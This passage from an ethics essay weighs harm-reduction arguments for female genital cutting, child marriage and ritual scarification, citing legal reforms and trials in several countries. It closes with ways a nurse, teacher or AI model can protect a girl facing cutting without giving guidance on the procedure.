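Macklin accepts that a minimal procedure could not reasonably count as a human rights violation, but she still rejects it, partly because of what it stands for. In her view, every form of the custom exists to make women acceptable to men, and a smaller cut still conveys that purpose. She compares it to the Confederate flag, which still flew outside the South Carolina statehouse in 2015, because a flag can express contempt for a whole group of people without injuring anyone.

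Arora and Jacobs reply that the custom does not always express oppression, and that even where it does, doctors should not speak of a nick and infibulation as if they were equally dangerous. They are right about the dangers, but Macklin can agree and still object to a clinic taking part in the ritual. Her argument is weaker where a community cuts both boys and girls and women run the girls' ceremony, although women can also enforce a rule that serves men. Weinstock refuses to compromise over genital cutting for a reason similar to Macklin's.

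Macklin then raises the practical problem that if a nick heals completely, a girl's future husband cannot tell that she had it. Cutting is often done in front of witnesses, but a doctor would presumably work in private. If the husband's family still demanded proof, the girl might be inspected, which Macklin calls demeaning. A nick that leaves no trace might therefore not satisfy the families it is meant for, and one that leaves a visible mark is less minimal. Guests can at least witness a ceremony that involves no cutting.

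It is just as hard to check that a "nick" was only a nick. Askew and colleagues cite a Sudanese study in which doctors examined women who said they had undergone a mild form, described as "just a prick". About a third had undergone infibulation, and all had lost the clitoris and inner folds of the vulva. The study shows that the name of a procedure is poor evidence of what was done to a girl, but not what would happen at a regulated clinic offering a nick, because these women had not gone to one. Medical training doesn't guarantee a minor cut either, since the Malaysian doctors cut more than the midwives they replaced.

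Arora and Jacobs concede that monitoring would be difficult. They suggest that trained professionals could do the procedure, as at Harborview, but then say this is neither practical nor necessary. They argue that a correct policy should not be rejected because it is difficult to enforce. That is a fair answer to someone who objects in principle. But their main argument for the proposal is that girls will suffer less, and permitting a procedure that is hard to monitor gives little assurance of that.

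The philosopher Arianne Shahvisi also doubted in her 2016 commentary that the plan would work. Going by Arora and Jacobs's reply, she was willing to regard a clean nick by a trained provider as ethically appropriate, and she agreed with them that classifications should focus on function. But she worried that the compromise would let some communities keep their traditional procedure while others had to give theirs up. Arora and Jacobs answered that the difference is justified because a community whose custom does serious harm has no claim to equal permission. Their answer is convincing on this point, since a family can't call the law unfair for forbidding a more dangerous injury.

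### Can a girl agree to it?

Shahvisi and the philosopher Brian Earp both pressed Arora and Jacobs on consent. Arora and Jacobs replied that most genital cutting happens to adolescents, who can give meaningful assent, and that a girl's assent must be mandatory. The first claim is mistaken, since many girls are cut before they turn five. The second is hard to reconcile with their original paper, where they describe a nick *in infancy* as a worthwhile trade if it prevents a later infibulation. They may mean that assent is mandatory only for girls old enough to give it. But then the safeguard doesn't protect the youngest girls, and families who expect a girl to refuse when she is older have a reason to have the procedure done sooner.

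An older girl's agreement may mean little too. If a thirteen-year-old in Seattle thinks her parents will otherwise take her to Somalia to be cut more severely, she has a strong reason to agree to a nick. Like the prisoner who asks for a surgeon to carry out his amputation, she is choosing the lesser of two injuries, which doesn't show that she wants either. A doctor would need to speak with her alone and be ready to protect her if she refused both. If the doctor can protect her, the nick is much less necessary.

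### Boys, girls and consistency

Boys' circumcision is legal almost everywhere, and it removes more tissue than a nick does. In their original paper, Arora and Jacobs assumed that circumcising boys is acceptable and argued that a society which allows it should also allow comparable procedures on girls. In their reply, they said they had mentioned boys only for context and denied that their case depends on this assumption, but their argument about equal treatment clearly does.

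The same comparison can lead to the opposite conclusion:

1. If it is acceptable to circumcise a healthy boy, it is acceptable to do something no more invasive to a girl.
2. It is acceptable to circumcise a healthy boy.
3. So it is acceptable to do something no more invasive to a girl.

The anthropologist Richard Shweder thinks Western countries should permit milder genital cutting for girls because they permit circumcision for boys. In *Against legalising female ‘circumcision’ of minors*, a reply to Shweder, Earp (2021) agrees that the law has a double standard, but he would remove it by opposing all medically unnecessary genital cutting of people who have not consented. Consistency alone cannot decide between these positions, because either would remove the double standard.

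Both were writing about the Dawoodi Bohra, the Shia community at the centre of the Detroit case. Buckler (2024) reports that the arrested doctor, Jumana Nagarwala, and others from the community protested that their practice was a minimal nick and not mutilation. Earp describes the custom as nicking, pricking or partly removing the clitoral hood. Harm reduction is a weak argument for legalising this custom, because the community is not using a mild cut to replace infibulation. The case for legalising it has to be based on tolerance and equal treatment.

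Some people distinguish between boys and girls by pointing to medical benefits, since the WHO supports voluntary male circumcision as protection against HIV in some countries. Earp answers that most of the claimed benefits come after a boy is old enough to decide, and that he can often get them in other ways. Macklin instead argues that the girls' custom expresses control over women in a way the boys' does not. Her distinction is harder to apply to a community that regards both rites as religious purification.

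Earp's case rests on what the child may later value. Nearly everyone would want a doctor to operate if it were urgently necessary to save their life, so it is safe to assume that a baby would agree. People do not agree so widely about purification or belonging to a group, and a child may reject the parents' religion. Earp quotes a 61-year-old Bohra woman who said she felt "robbed and cheated" by the procedure she underwent at seven. She was responding to a survey that did not use random sampling, and Shweder cites another in which Bohra women overwhelmingly supported the practice. Earp argues that majority support does not settle the matter, because a supporter who was left uncut could still choose the procedure as an adult, but the 61-year-old could not undo hers.

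This argument can understate the drawbacks of waiting. Jewish law prescribes circumcision on the eighth day, so parents who waited until a son could consent would be giving up the rite as they understand it. A man circumcised at twenty may also face a more difficult operation than a baby would. These are good reasons to be careful about bans, and Earp himself questions whether prosecuting parents would be wise, at least in the near future. He also limits the argument to Western liberal democracies and takes no position on societies where families and communities make such decisions together. But tradition and convenience, though reasons for adults to want the rite, do not show that the child would agree to it.

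Earp argued that permitting minor cutting would mean rewriting the law of assault. Arora and Jacobs reply that the law already distinguishes degrees of violence and intent, so parents may pierce a baby's ears but may not burn her with a cigarette. Ear piercing does show that states tolerate some small injuries without a child's consent. Earp would answer that children learn early that their genitals are private, and that an adult who touches them without a good reason has done something worse than pierce an ear. Buckler's suggestion that cutting is better understood as an interaction between people than as a modification of the body supports this answer, because even when a nick heals and leaves no modification, an adult has still cut a child's genitals.

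### The costs of refusing every compromise

In June 2016, *The Economist* suggested that governments should ban the worst forms of genital cutting and permit the "least nasty version". The campaign network End FGM EU (2016) replied that every form violates a girl's rights, however little harm it does and whoever performs it. This policy of opposing all genital cutting, regardless of severity, is called *zero tolerance*. It gives its supporters a simple rule that clinics cannot interpret loosely. In 2025, 26 researchers argued that the policy also harms the people it is supposed to protect.

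Ahmadu and colleagues, who include Earp, Shahvisi and Shweder, do not propose a nick, and they disagree among themselves about cutting children. Some oppose all cutting without consent, some would allow religious procedures for boys but not girls, and others would leave the decision to parents unless there is serious harm. They agree that campaigners describe a range of practices as if they were all infibulation, and that families from Africa and Asia are harmed as a result.

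Some of the examples Ahmadu and colleagues give are hard to dismiss. In Australia, authorities subjected two girls to examinations over six years before both sides in the case agreed that there was no evidence of injury. In England and Wales, courts can take away the passports of girls considered at risk. Women who see a doctor about something unrelated may be asked about their genitals, and some then avoid healthcare. Ahmadu and colleagues also raise the double standard over labiaplasty on minors. These examples justify demanding better evidence before the state intervenes, and applying the same standard to cosmetic surgery. They don't require a country to permit a nick, because it can forbid cutting without examining girls on the basis of a rumour.

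The essay also argues that campaigns can cause distress by teaching women to see their bodies as maimed and to blame an old procedure for every later pain. That may happen to some women. But a woman who feels worse after learning what someone did to her at seven may have understood it correctly, in which case the cutting partly caused her distress.

Critics reacted angrily. Burrage (2026), in *Are anti-FGM campaigns harmful*, regards opposing the practice as a basic human rights and medical duty, and objects that the essay shifts attention from the damage the practice does to alleged harms of campaigning. Why Evolution Is True's *Kathleen Stock on female genital mutilation, cultural relativism* (2025) reports a critique by the philosopher Kathleen Stock and accuses the essay of whitewashing mutilation. That charge is unfair as a description of all 26 authors, because several of them want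 more children protected. Burrage's complaint about emphasis is stronger. The essay gives a great deal of attention to migrants in rich countries, where cutting is rare, and little to girls in countries where it is common and sometimes fatal. Its criticisms of policing in Bristol or Stockholm may be sound and still not help a nurse in Somalia decide what to do.

### New York's rule on oral suction

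New York City's attempt to regulate a rite performed on boys shows how a compromise can work out in practice. In some strictly Orthodox Jewish communities, the circumciser uses his mouth to draw blood from the baby's wound, a custom called *metzitzah b'peh*. This can pass on herpes, which is usually mild in adults but can kill a newborn. The city's health department counted 11 boys infected between 2000 and 2011 with confirmed or probable exposure to the custom. Ten went to hospital and two died.

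The department estimated the risk at 24.4 infections per 100,000 exposed babies, 3.4 times the rate among boys who had probably not been exposed, or about 17 additional infections per 100,000. Each baby's risk was small, but the illness was serious and avoidable, since many Orthodox rabbis accept a sterile tube in place of direct contact. Unlike the nick, the tube removed one danger from a rite that was already legal.

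In September 2012, New York City's Board of Health decided to require parental consent for direct oral suction during circumcision rather than ban it. Circumcisers had to have a parent sign a form warning that the health department advised against the practice and that it could lead to brain damage or death. Orthodox Jewish organisations sued, arguing that the rule interfered with their religion and forced circumcisers to deliver the government's message. In 2014, a federal appeals court held that the rule singled out a religious practice and that the city would have to meet a demanding constitutional test to keep it.

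The city never had to meet that test. Many circumcisers had ignored the form, and Mayor Bill de Blasio's administration reached an agreement with a group of rabbis in early 2015. The Board of Health repealed the requirement that September. In its place, hospitals and clinics would give parents information about the risk. If a baby became infected, community leaders would help identify the circumciser and have him tested. If his virus matched the baby's, the city would bar him from the practice for life.

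Infections occurred under both policies. By 2017, when the department ordered two circumcisers to stop, it had counted more than twenty infected boys since 2000. There were too few cases each year to tell which policy worked better. Both relied on the people most committed to the custom to keep babies safe. Under the first, circumcisers had to hand out a form warning against their own practice, and parents signed to accept the risk on their son's behalf. Under the second, the department could stop a circumciser only after he had infected a child, and only if someone named him, which some families declined to do.

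## Does the same reasoning apply to child marriage and scarification?

Helping a father arrange his fifteen-year-old daughter's wedding is different from having a nurse cut a girl's genitals. Genital cutting takes minutes, and much of the argument about it concerns how dangerous the procedure is. A wedding is rarely dangerous in itself. The harm comes over the following years, when the girl may drop out of school, have a baby too young, or live with a violent husband. Scarification is more like genital cutting because it is quick and leaves a permanent injury, but the injury is usually smaller, and a clean blade can prevent much of the medical danger.

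### Can anyone make a child marriage safer?

Relatives cannot prevent these harms by changing how the wedding is held, but they can try to negotiate better terms. They might look for a groom closer to the girl's age, or ask his family to let her stay in school. This is the nearest thing to a milder version of child marriage, and it depends on the husband's family keeping its word once she lives with them.

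Prothom Alo's *How Tania stopped her own child marriage* describes a seventeen-year-old in Bangladesh who, under pressure, told her relatives she might marry if she could continue her education. The groom's family refused. In Prothom Alo's *Child marriage in Bangladesh*, another groom's family promised to pay for a schoolgirl's education. Within a month of the wedding, her husband was demanding a dowry to fund his business, and within three months she had suffered abuse and was divorced.

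These are two cases, but surveys also suggest that few girls stay at school after marrying. *A Signal to End Child Marriage* (Buchmann, Field and colleagues, 2021) found that only 7% of married girls aged 17 to 19 in the part of rural Bangladesh it studied were in secondary school. A government scholarship programme there excludes married girls. Girls who have had the ceremony but not yet moved in with their husbands often stay at school, but this stage usually lasts only a few months. Extending it would help, but parents who can persuade a groom to wait two years for his wife to move in could probably get him to delay the wedding that long instead.

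### Helping the marriage or helping the wife

Finding the groom, forging a birth certificate or talking the girl into agreeing helps to bring the marriage about, whereas giving a married girl contraception, getting her back into school or finding her a lawyer helps with what comes afterwards. The same distinction separates the nurse who cuts from the nurse who treats the bleeding. It matters even more for marriage, because a marriage can last for decades, and throughout that time people who had no part in the wedding can help the girl.

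The girl can also ask for this help herself. A sixteen-year-old wife who wants to avoid pregnancy would bear the risk herself, so her request is much closer to the drug user's request for a syringe than to the mother's request to the nurse. She may have had far less choice about her situation than he had about his, which is a further reason to help her. Contraception is also unlikely to encourage many child marriages, since parents mostly arrange them for other reasons.

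Some girls who marry as children want to leave the marriage. *Report reveals hidden reality of child marriage* (VP and Dotto, 2025) describes interviews by the charity Plan International with more than 250 girls in 15 countries who had married or entered a union before eighteen. More than one in four had sought a divorce, left, or seen the relationship end, including a girl in Bangladesh who married at fourteen and divorced at fifteen. Many of these girls then felt unprepared for life on their own, and some faced stigma and abuse for leaving.

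The law often makes it harder to leave a child marriage. A review of Bangladeshi law by UNFPA and UNICEF, summarised in Prothom Alo's *Media explore what child marriage law reform would mean for girls*, found that the country punishes people who arrange a child marriage but leaves the marriage valid and gives the girl no direct way to annul it. The two UN agencies want such marriages to be *voidable*, meaning that the child could choose to have a court cancel hers. Many countries in South Asia have no specific rules for annulling a child marriage or make annulment difficult, according to Equality Now's *Conflicting Child Marriage Laws Leave Girls Unprotected in South Asia* (2026). Some set time limits or require proof that the couple never had sex, which few child brides could provide.

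Registering a marriage can be either kind of help. For a girl who is already living as a wife, it may secure her rights. Equality Now points out that Sri Lanka does not require Muslims to register their marriages, which makes divorce, maintenance and custody harder to obtain. In Bangladesh, Muslim marriage contracts state how much the husband must pay his wife if they divorce, an average of about $2,200 in the sample Buchmann and colleagues studied. A wife presumably has a better chance of collecting this money if she can produce the contract.

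But registration can also protect the husband. *Whatever happened to the U.S. campaign to ban child marriage?* (Thiagarajan, 2026) reports that more than 314,000 minors legally married in the United States between 2000 and 2021. The campaign group Unchained At Last estimates that in at least 66,415 of those marriages, the bride was so young that sex with her would normally have been a crime. In roughly 90% of these cases, an exemption for married couples shielded the adult spouse from prosecution. The official who registered such a marriage gave the husband a legal defence, while the girl may have found it harder to hire a lawyer, file for divorce or get protection from abuse.

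Lawmakers can give a girl most of the benefits of registering an underage union without giving her husband any. They can let her claim maintenance and custody after the union without treating it as valid or exempting him from the criminal law.

### Bangladesh's special clause

Most countries set the minimum age of marriage at eighteen but allow exceptions, often with the consent of parents or a judge. Governments sometimes defend these exceptions as harm reduction. They argue that if some girls will marry early whatever the law says, it is better for a court to examine the match than for the couple to marry in secret.

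In February 2017, Bangladesh's parliament replaced its 1929 child marriage law with an Act that kept the minimum ages at eighteen for women and twenty-one for men. The Act raised the maximum prison sentence for an adult who marries a child from one month to two years, and the maximum fine a hundredfold. But it also let courts approve younger marriages in "special circumstances", with the parents' permission and no minimum age. According to JURIST's *Bangladesh passes law allowing some child marriages* (2017), officials said this exception would give pregnant girls a legal escape from social ridicule.

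A fifteen-year-old who is pregnant and unmarried may suffer badly from the ridicule. But marriage may tie her for years to a man who abused her, and it does nothing for her health or schooling. She could also escape some of the ridicule by moving in with an aunt or changing schools. The clause alters the girl's future to accommodate her neighbours' contempt and does nothing to reduce that contempt.

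Opponents of the clause then had to decide whether to pursue harm reduction themselves. Human Rights Watch's *Bangladesh legalizing child marriage threatens girls safety* (2017) called the law a devastating step backward, yet also asked the government to adopt regulations quickly to limit its harms. A later review, summarised by ReliefWeb, proposed a minimum age for the exception, a list of situations in which judges must refuse, and confirmation by the Supreme Court before any approval takes effect. People can consistently ask for safeguards in a law they want to abolish, because they are not helping anyone to marry a child and the safeguards can only reduce the number of approvals.

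Amirapu, Asadullah and Wahhaj (2025), in *Can the law affect attitudes and behavior*, tested how families react to news of a strict law and of one softened by an exception. In 2018, before most villagers had heard of the new Act, the researchers showed adults in 80 villages short dramas about child marriage. The control group's version mentioned only the old law. A second group learned about the harsher punishments, and a third learned about both the punishments and the special clause. The researchers then telephoned mothers to ask whether their daughters, aged 13 to 17 at the start, had married.

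| | Increase in marriages after 5 months | Increase in marriages after 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| **Heard about the punishments** | 7.2 percentage points | 7.3 percentage points |
| **Heard about the punishments and the clause** | 2.4 points (not statistically significant) | 3.9 points (not statistically significant) |

News of the punishments therefore seems to have increased early marriage, but only in families where the father or an elder had watched the video as well as the mother. Amirapu and colleagues suggest that some parents hurried to marry off their daughters before the authorities enforced the law, and that elders reacted against the law because it was so far from their views.

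Families who heard about the clause reacted less strongly, as its defenders had hoped, but the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The five-month results covered only 261 girls, so an increase of seven percentage points in one group amounts to about six marriages. In a longer follow-up, the risk of marriage among girls whose families knew of the clause rose after the government published its rules for applying the Act. King's College London's *Child marriage law 'backlash' causes rise in under-age brides* (2025) suggests that elders thought the clause gave them "legal cover". Neither group had fewer early marriages than the control group, so the experiment provides no evidence that the clause protects girls. The experiment also cannot show whether the Act as a whole worked, because all the families were living under it.

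National figures are mixed. Among women aged 20 to 24, the share who had married before eighteen fell from 51.4% in 2019 to 47.2% in 2025. But the share of girls aged 15 to 19 who were currently married rose from 32.9% to 38.9%, a worrying increase that reflects more recent marriages. The UN review recommends repealing the clause. According to IANS's *B'desh home to 41.6 million child brides*, the review also criticizes the Act for never defining the special circumstances, which leaves the term open to misuse.

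### Indonesia's court dispensations

Indonesia has used exceptions on a much larger scale. A 2019 amendment raised the minimum marriage age for girls from sixteen to nineteen, the same as for boys (Indonesia at Melbourne, 2020). Parents can still ask a court for a *dispensation* to let a younger child marry if they have "pressing reasons".

Syuroya and Husnayain (2025) cite Supreme Court reports showing that marriage dispensation cases rose from 24,864 in 2019 to 64,196 in 2020, then fell to 32,529 by 2024. They conclude that dispensation has changed from an exception into an ordinary procedure, a substitute route to early marriage.

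The dispensation numbers don't show that child marriage became more common. Before the amendment, according to UNICEF's *Revealing the Truth of Marriage Dispensation*, a girl needed a dispensation only if she was under sixteen. Afterwards, girls of sixteen, seventeen and eighteen needed one too, so the count would have jumped even if the same girls had married. The pandemic may also have pushed some families towards early marriage in 2020. The later fall is also ambiguous, because families may have given up the marriages or gone ahead without a dispensation.

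Judges cannot protect girls whose parents never ask for permission, and most marriages of children and adolescents in Indonesia never reach a court. *Supporting the Implementation of The National Strategy* estimates that about 400,000 children and adolescents marry there each year, nearly nine in ten of them girls. Even in 2020, when court cases peaked, judges handled roughly one case for every six such marriages.

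When families do ask, the court hearing could be useful. Rohmah and Andrina (2021) found that judges had rejected requests because the couple were too immature, because the marriage would harm the children, or because the parents could not show that it was urgent. A hearing also gives an outsider a chance to ask the girl what she wants. But a hearing is better than a secret wedding only if judges refuse often enough to change what parents do. If they approve nearly every request, the hearing mainly adds a court's authority to the parents' decision.

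### Mexico without exceptions

In 2008, every Mexican state let some minors marry. By the end of 2018, 30 of the 32 states had set the minimum age at eighteen with no exceptions. Because they did so at different times, Bellés-Obrero and Lombardi (2023), in *Will You Marry Me, Later?*, could compare changes in states that had adopted the ban with changes in states that had not yet adopted it.

The ban succeeded in reducing registered marriages, which fell by 49% among girls of sixteen and seventeen as a result. Very few couples evaded the ban by marrying in another state, and there was no sign that girls were lying about their ages.

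But girls' school attendance did not rise after the ban, and Bellés-Obrero and Lombardi could rule out an average gain of more than 2.4 percentage points. First births did not fall either, and they could rule out a drop of more than about 4%. The reason may be that informal unions replaced marriages. In birth records, the share of mothers aged sixteen and seventeen who were married fell after the ban, and the share living with a partner in an informal union rose by the same amount.

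This evidence comes only from girls who had babies, so it is less certain that informal unions replaced marriages among girls who did not. But 62% of the women who married as children before the reform had their first child before eighteen, so the records cover a large part of the group.

"They will do it anyway" was therefore largely true of these Mexican couples, partly because informal unions were an acceptable alternative. Such unions already made up more than two-thirds of child marriages among women born in the early 1990s. Bellés-Obrero and Lombardi contrast this with Mississippi, which raised its marriage age in 1957, when few American couples lived together unmarried. Births there fell and more children enrolled in school. They also cite a study of Ethiopia in which a higher legal age reduced child marriage and infant deaths.

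The Mexican ban did not clearly make things worse, either. Young mothers received as much prenatal care as before, and their babies were as healthy. Women in informal unions may still be worse off later because they can't claim a pension from their partner after separating, as a wife can after a divorce, though an informal union is easier to leave. A country with customs like Mexico's therefore has little to gain from bringing back the exceptions, but it also can't expect a ban on weddings to keep girls in school.

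### Paying families to wait

An experiment in Bangladesh tested much more directly whether families will marry off their daughters regardless. Buchmann and colleagues, working with the charity Save the Children, randomly assigned 460 rural communities to different programmes. In some, a family with an unmarried daughter aged 15 to 17 received cooking oil every four months until she married or turned 18. The oil was worth about $16 a year, roughly 2% of an average dowry. Staff visited without warning to check that the girl was still living with her parents.

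The final analysis covered 15,576 young women, whose parents answered questions four and a half years after the programme ended. Among girls who had been fifteen at the start, and so could receive oil for the full two years, the results were:

| | Without the oil | Change with the oil |
|---|---|---|
| **Married before 18** | 38.5% | 7.5 percentage points lower |
| **Gave birth before 20** | 32.6% | 4.0 points lower |
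| **Still in education at about 22** | 27.8% | 5.0 points higher |

The last row covers only girls who were in school when the programme began.

A few bottles of oil prevented about one in five of the early marriages. Someone who told a registrar in 2008 that a particular girl would marry early anyway would therefore have had about an 80% chance of being right. A helper working out whether her involvement would leave a girl better off could reach the opposite answer if she treated that chance as a certainty.

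The result is less surprising given that parents said, on average, that the ideal age for a woman to marry was 20, yet their daughters married at a little over 18. Buchmann and colleagues explain the gap by *signalling*. Grooms' families want an obedient bride but cannot easily tell whether a girl is obedient, and they may suspect one who waits of being too independent. Parents therefore marry their daughters early to avoid that suspicion, even if nearly everyone would prefer to wait. The oil gave families a reason to delay that did not suggest independence. In line with this theory, some girls who lived near the programme but could not receive the oil also married later.

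A second programme taught girls about their rights, health and negotiation. It made their views less traditional but did not reduce early marriage, and their families paid about 7% more in dowry. If the theory is right, a programme known for making girls more independent strengthens the suspicion that leads parents to marry their daughters early.

The trial measured the effect of making it slightly more attractive to delay marriage, which is different from the effect of a registrar refusing to register one. The method would also be hard to copy for genital cutting, because staff would have to examine a girl's body to check for it. They could tell whether a girl had married by visiting her home, because brides usually move out.

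Families also change their minds without payment. Tania's relatives cited poverty and her safety when they pressed her and her mother, who did not want the marriage, to agree to it. After Tania earned top marks in her exams, two of her teachers and a local human rights activist argued with the family and took her to a government official, who put further pressure on the relatives. They dropped the plan, and Tania is now studying science at college.

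### Marks chosen and marks imposed

An adult who asks for ritual scars consents to them, as he might to a tattoo, so a health worker can help protect him from infection without wronging anyone. An infant whose relatives have him marked has not consented, and nobody can tell in advance whether he will grow up proud of the scars, indifferent to them, or ashamed of them. Marks on the face are especially hard to escape because everyone he meets can see them and may draw conclusions about his origins, whereas genital cutting is usually hidden from strangers. A boy of fifteen who wants the scars his friends are getting falls somewhere between the infant and the adult.

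The clearest medical danger is infection. Blood left on a blade can pass hepatitis B, hepatitis C and HIV from one person to the next. Hepatitis B can survive outside the body for at least a week. It is a particular worry for babies because, according to WHO, about 95% of infections in infancy and early childhood become chronic, which can lead to cirrhosis or liver cancer decades later. A dirty wound can also cause tetanus, even if nobody else has used the blade. Some people develop thick, raised scars called keloids, which clean equipment does not prevent.

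No one knows how many children catch a disease from shared scarification blades. People with ritual scars may also have had other exposures to blood, such as unsterile injections, so a higher rate of hepatitis among them would not prove that the blades caused it. But the route of infection is understood well enough for health workers to know that children should not share blades.

### Nigeria's ban and the decline of facial marks

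Nigeria's Child's Rights Act of 2003 forbids tattooing or marking a child's skin, or having someone else do it. The penalty is a fine of up to 5,000 naira (a few US dollars today), up to a month in prison, or both. Lawmakers evidently considered scarring a much less serious wrong than marrying a child, which the same Act punishes with a fine of 500,000 naira, five years in prison, or both.

The Act applies in a state only if that state has passed its own version, and some northern states took about two decades to do so. Because the Act treats everyone under eighteen as a child, it forbids even a willing seventeen-year-old to get a tattoo, which is hard to justify as protection from relatives.

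Facial marks were going out of favour decades before the ban. Among the Yoruba of south-western Nigeria, they once identified a person's town or lineage, which could matter a lot during war and slave raiding. That purpose disappeared, and people with marks were increasingly mocked. The marks are now much more common among old people than young people. The ban may have discouraged some of the families that still marked their children, but it cannot have started the decline.

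Without a national survey, nobody can say how fast the custom is declining. Scarring meant to heal or protect may well outlast scarring that marks lineage, since parents will continue to worry about sick babies. Families who scar twins to ward off evil, for example, do not need others to recognise the marks.

### Are clean blades a better case than medical cutting?

Supplying clean blades for scarification is easier to defend as harm reduction than having a nurse cut girls. Like needle exchange, using a new blade for each child helps prevent infection from passing from one person to the next. A health worker can supply the blades without making any cuts herself, and doing so contributes little to the practice because razor blades are cheap and families can buy them in a shop.

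A nurse may not need to supply anything. If she tells a whole village never to share blades, she protects men who visit the barber and adults who want ritual scars, as well as children. Nobody could reasonably take this as approval of marking infants. Vaccination is better still. It protects a baby well against hepatitis B and tetanus, whether or not his relatives mark him, and the nurse who gives it has no part in the custom. But there is no vaccine against HIV or hepatitis C, so advice about blades would still be useful.

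Making scarification safer is also less likely to prolong the custom than making genital cutting safer. Health worries have kept some families from genital cutting, but Yoruba families seem to have given up facial marks mainly because the marks lost their purpose and became embarrassing.

How much good sterile equipment does depends on the mark. For a few tiny scars on a baby's stomach, infection may be most of the harm, and preventing it leaves the child with marks he may hardly notice. For long scars across both cheeks, the greater harm may be that he has to wear them for life without having chosen them, which sterile equipment doesn't prevent. A health worker who gave a family blades to make such scars would be helping with a serious wrong to the child, even if a smaller one than genital cutting.

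Scarification done as medicine requires a different response. Parents who have a sick baby scarred want the baby to recover, and the greatest danger may be that they delay seeing a doctor. Providing a clean blade would leave the illness untreated. A nurse who treats the illness gives the parents what they wanted, so she may not have to argue about custom. She has nothing comparable to offer parents who want their daughter cut so that she will be marriageable.

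### The three customs compared

| | Genital cutting | Child marriage | Scarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can the child undo it?** | No, although surgery can relieve some of the damage | Partly. She can leave, but she cannot get back the lost years or undo a birth | Rarely. Scars may fade but seldom disappear |
| **Is there a safer version?** | Yes, but the girl is still injured, and nobody can easily check how much was cut | Hardly. Delay helps much more than better terms | Yes for infection, no for the scar |
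| **What does a helper contribute?** | Often the injury itself | Legal standing, a groom, or persuasion | Usually equipment or advice |

Of the three practices, child marriage is the easiest to end after it has begun and the hardest to make safer at the start. People who want to reduce its harm therefore have good reason to focus on delaying the wedding or helping the wife, rather than on making the wedding safer. With genital cutting and scarification, the child can mostly be protected only beforehand, so a helper who refuses to take part needs to find another way to protect the child quickly.

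The claim that someone else would do it is also stronger in some cases than in others. Parents who want their son marked can buy a blade almost anywhere, so a shopkeeper who refuses to sell them one changes little. A traditional cutter may replace a nurse, though perhaps at greater risk to the girl. But relatives cannot grant themselves a court's permission. If judges refuse, the couple may still live together, as many did in Mexico, but the husband does not get the protection that a legal marriage can give him.

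## What help can a nurse, a teacher or an AI model still give?

A mother writes that her husband's family will have her seven-year-old daughter cut next month, and she asks how to make it safer. She doesn't say what she thinks of the plan. She might send this to a nurse she trusts, her daughter's teacher, or an AI model such as ChatGPT or Claude. Any of them can refuse to help with the cutting and still do a lot for the girl.

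### Eight possible answers

The mother may be asking for instructions, or she may only want her daughter to survive. One way to sort the possible answers is by whether the relatives could use them to carry out the cutting.

| Kind of help | What it may do for the girl | Does it help the relatives cut her? |
|---|---|---|
| **Persuasion** | Change the family's plan | No |
| **Support in resisting relatives** | Give her mother allies | No |
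| **Delay** | Give the family time to reconsider | No, unless the helper promises to cut her later |
| **A ceremony without cutting** | Give her the celebration without the injury | No |
| **Protection services** | Stop relatives who will not listen | No |
| **Recognising an emergency** | Get her to a hospital in time | Not directly, though it may reassure them |
| **Treatment afterwards** | Limit the damage | No, unless they arrange it beforehand |
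| **Guidance on carrying out the cutting** | Perhaps reduce bleeding or infection | Yes |

Of the eight kinds of help in the table, only guidance works by improving the act itself. A nurse, a teacher or an AI model can refuse to give guidance and still offer the other seven.

### Changing the plan

The helper should begin by asking the mother what she wants and who will make the decision. If she opposes the cutting, her husband is probably her most valuable ally against his family. In Sudan, fathers had joined the discussion in most of the households that decided against cutting. A nurse could offer to talk to him about the dangers. A teacher may have more influence with a father who is proud of his daughter's schoolwork. In Bangladesh, two teachers helped persuade Tania's relatives to call off her marriage.

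The best argument depends on the family's reasons. Relatives who believe that their religion requires cutting may listen to an imam who disagrees. If the family is worried about the girl's marriage prospects, a neighbour whose uncut daughters have married well may be more convincing than a doctor.

Several hesitant allies together can be more likely to stop the cutting than a mother expects. Suppose her husband, an uncle and a family friend each have a 30% chance of objecting firmly enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 66%. The chance would be lower if all three defer to the grandmother. Still, a mother who believes nothing can be done may have asked only one of them.

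In *Cluster randomised trial of a health system strengthening approach applying person-centred communication*, Balde, Ndavi and colleagues tested whether health workers can change women's minds about genital cutting during ordinary appointments. The trial ran in 180 antenatal clinics in Guinea, Kenya and Somalia in 2020 and 2021. All the clinics received guidance on cutting. Staff at a randomly chosen group also learned *person-centred communication*, in which a health worker asks a patient what she believes about cutting and responds to her reasons instead of lecturing her. The training also asked the nurses and midwives to question their own beliefs.

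Staff who had the training raised the subject with patients much more often, and their patients were less likely to support cutting or to intend it for a daughter. *A person-centred approach to female genital mutilation prevention* (2024), a summary of the trial, calls it the first randomised evidence that a health service can help prevent cutting by working on social norms.

The trial measured what women said over a few months, not whether their daughters were later cut. A woman who has just heard a midwife argue against cutting may give the answer she thinks the midwife would like. The patients were also pregnant, so most had years to act if they changed their minds, whereas this mother has a month and faces relatives who have already made a plan. The results are a good reason to train nurses, but they don't show how likely this nurse is to succeed. ISRCTN's *Scale up of female genital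 mutilation prevention and care in primary care*, an entry in a register of clinical studies, describes a follow-up that extends the approach in Guinea and Kenya.

### Waiting, or celebrating without the cut

Relatives who won't call off the cutting may agree to postpone it for a reason such as school exams, an illness or an absent uncle. They give up little by waiting because they can still have the girl cut next year, but cutting can't be undone. The nurse shouldn't secure a delay by promising to do the cutting later, since that would give the relatives a skilled cutter and a date.

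Where cutting marks a girl's passage into womanhood, the family may accept an *alternative rite of passage*, which keeps the teaching, the gifts and the public recognition but leaves out the cutting. Women's groups in Kenya began organising these rites in the 1990s. The ceremonies usually combine several days of instruction with a celebration in front of relatives and neighbours.

The evidence for these ceremonies is encouraging but hard to interpret. The families who take part had often already decided against cutting, and the organisers usually campaign in the same villages, so the ceremony may have contributed little to any fall in cutting there. Attendance is also a poor measure of success, because some girls who took part in an alternative rite were also cut. The ceremonies seem to work best where people have debated the custom for some time and can use the ceremony to act on their decision.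 They are of little use where families cut babies in private.

If the mother's in-laws have planned a feast, she could suggest keeping the date but leaving out the cutting. They would not have to disappoint their guests, and the grandmother could still preside. The family could arrange this within a month, which would be hard to do for an organised programme for groups of girls.

### When the relatives will not listen

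If persuasion is failing and the date is close, child protection staff, the police, a court or a women's shelter may have to stop the relatives, depending on the country. In England and Wales, a court can take away a girl's passport if her family plans to have her cut abroad. Where the authorities do little, a girl may be safer staying with her maternal grandmother for a few months.

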